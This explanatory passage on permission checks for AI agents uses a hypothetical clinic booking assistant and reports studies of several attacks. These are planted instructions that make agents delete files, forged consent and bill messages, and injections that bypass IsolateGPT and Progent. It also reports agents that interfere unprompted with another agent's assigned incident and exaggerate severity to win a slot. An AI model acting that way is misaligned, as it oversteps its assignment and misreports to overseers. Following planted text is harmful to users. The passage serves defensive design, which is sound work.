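Permission checks don't detect when a permitted action is the wrong one. In 42 of Leong's trials, the software had issued a valid token for a directory, and a correctly signed record contained hostile instructions to delete files there. The agent deleted files in 31 of these trials. The monitor didn't block the deletions because the signature was genuine and the files were within the token's scope.

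The clinic faces this problem most with its staff. A receptionist must be able to look up any patient who calls, so row-level security lets her assistant access nearly the whole table. If planted text gets the assistant to cancel a patient's appointment, the cancellation reaches the database as an ordinary change from a receptionist's account.

The clinic could give the assistant less access than the receptionist has. When she asks for a summary of the day's appointments, the software could open a session that can read only that day's rows and has no email tool. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, doubts that organisations can do this widely, because they grant permissions by job, which changes slowly, but assign work by task, which may change every hour. The clinic could still do it for a few routine requests.

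Kanchi studied how agents use permissions that exceed their assigned work when nobody has attacked them. In one simulation, two agents each handled a security incident and competed for a single slot to resolve it. Each could alter the other's incident but had been assigned only its own. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24. A monitor that enforced the assignments stopped all the interference. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in a combined 100 runs, so the behaviour varies a good deal by model. The interference in the first simulation also contradicts Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents exceed their permissions only when an outsider prompts them.

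The monitor did not prevent all harm. An agent could stay within its assignment and still take the slot from the other agent by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Patient 20417 could do much the same by telling the repaired booking assistant that her sore knee is an emergency. If the assistant gives her the next urgent appointment, it changes only her own booking, but somebody who needs the slot more has to wait. The clinic would need a nurse to assess urgent requests, because rules about database rows cannot detect a false symptom.

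Sometimes the user explicitly asks the agent to obey a document. For example, a receptionist might tell the agent to pay the bill in an attachment, and the bill might be forged. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that such cases are among the few attacks that still succeed against CaMeL and similar systems, and suggests that they mark a limit of tracking where data came from. The system correctly tracks the data as untrusted, but the user has told the agent to act on it.

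### Permission checks run by a language model

A company could use a second model to judge whether an action is appropriate as well as permitted. In Kanchi's simulation, a model judge read each proposed action and the list of assignments. Like the rule-based monitor, it blocked every act of interference but missed exaggerated severity. The judge missed it because it mostly checked whose incident the action named. It added 10 to 30 model calls per run, with a typical delay of 0.82 seconds each, whereas the rule-based monitor added none. Kanchi didn't test agents that tried to deceive the judge.

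A language model that makes permission decisions can be manipulated like any other model. In the privacy simulations described earlier, an agent instructed to obtain consent accepted a forged message in which the attacker consented on someone else's behalf. IsolateGPT uses a language model to plan work and assign it to separate compartments, and Ji and colleagues got past it by planting text in the documents the system retrieved.

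The same weakness affects defences in which code enforces rules that a model has written. Progent has the agent's model write a list of permitted actions and update it after each tool call. Xu and colleagues found that these lists let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Within the Qwen3 family, attacks on Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest. The largest model also followed planted instructions more readily than the smallest when neither had a defence.

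The clinic can use a model to flag suspicious requests for a person to review, or to refuse requests that the rules allow. It should not let a model grant access that the rules deny, because patient 20417 could then try again to get access by claiming to be the on-call doctor.
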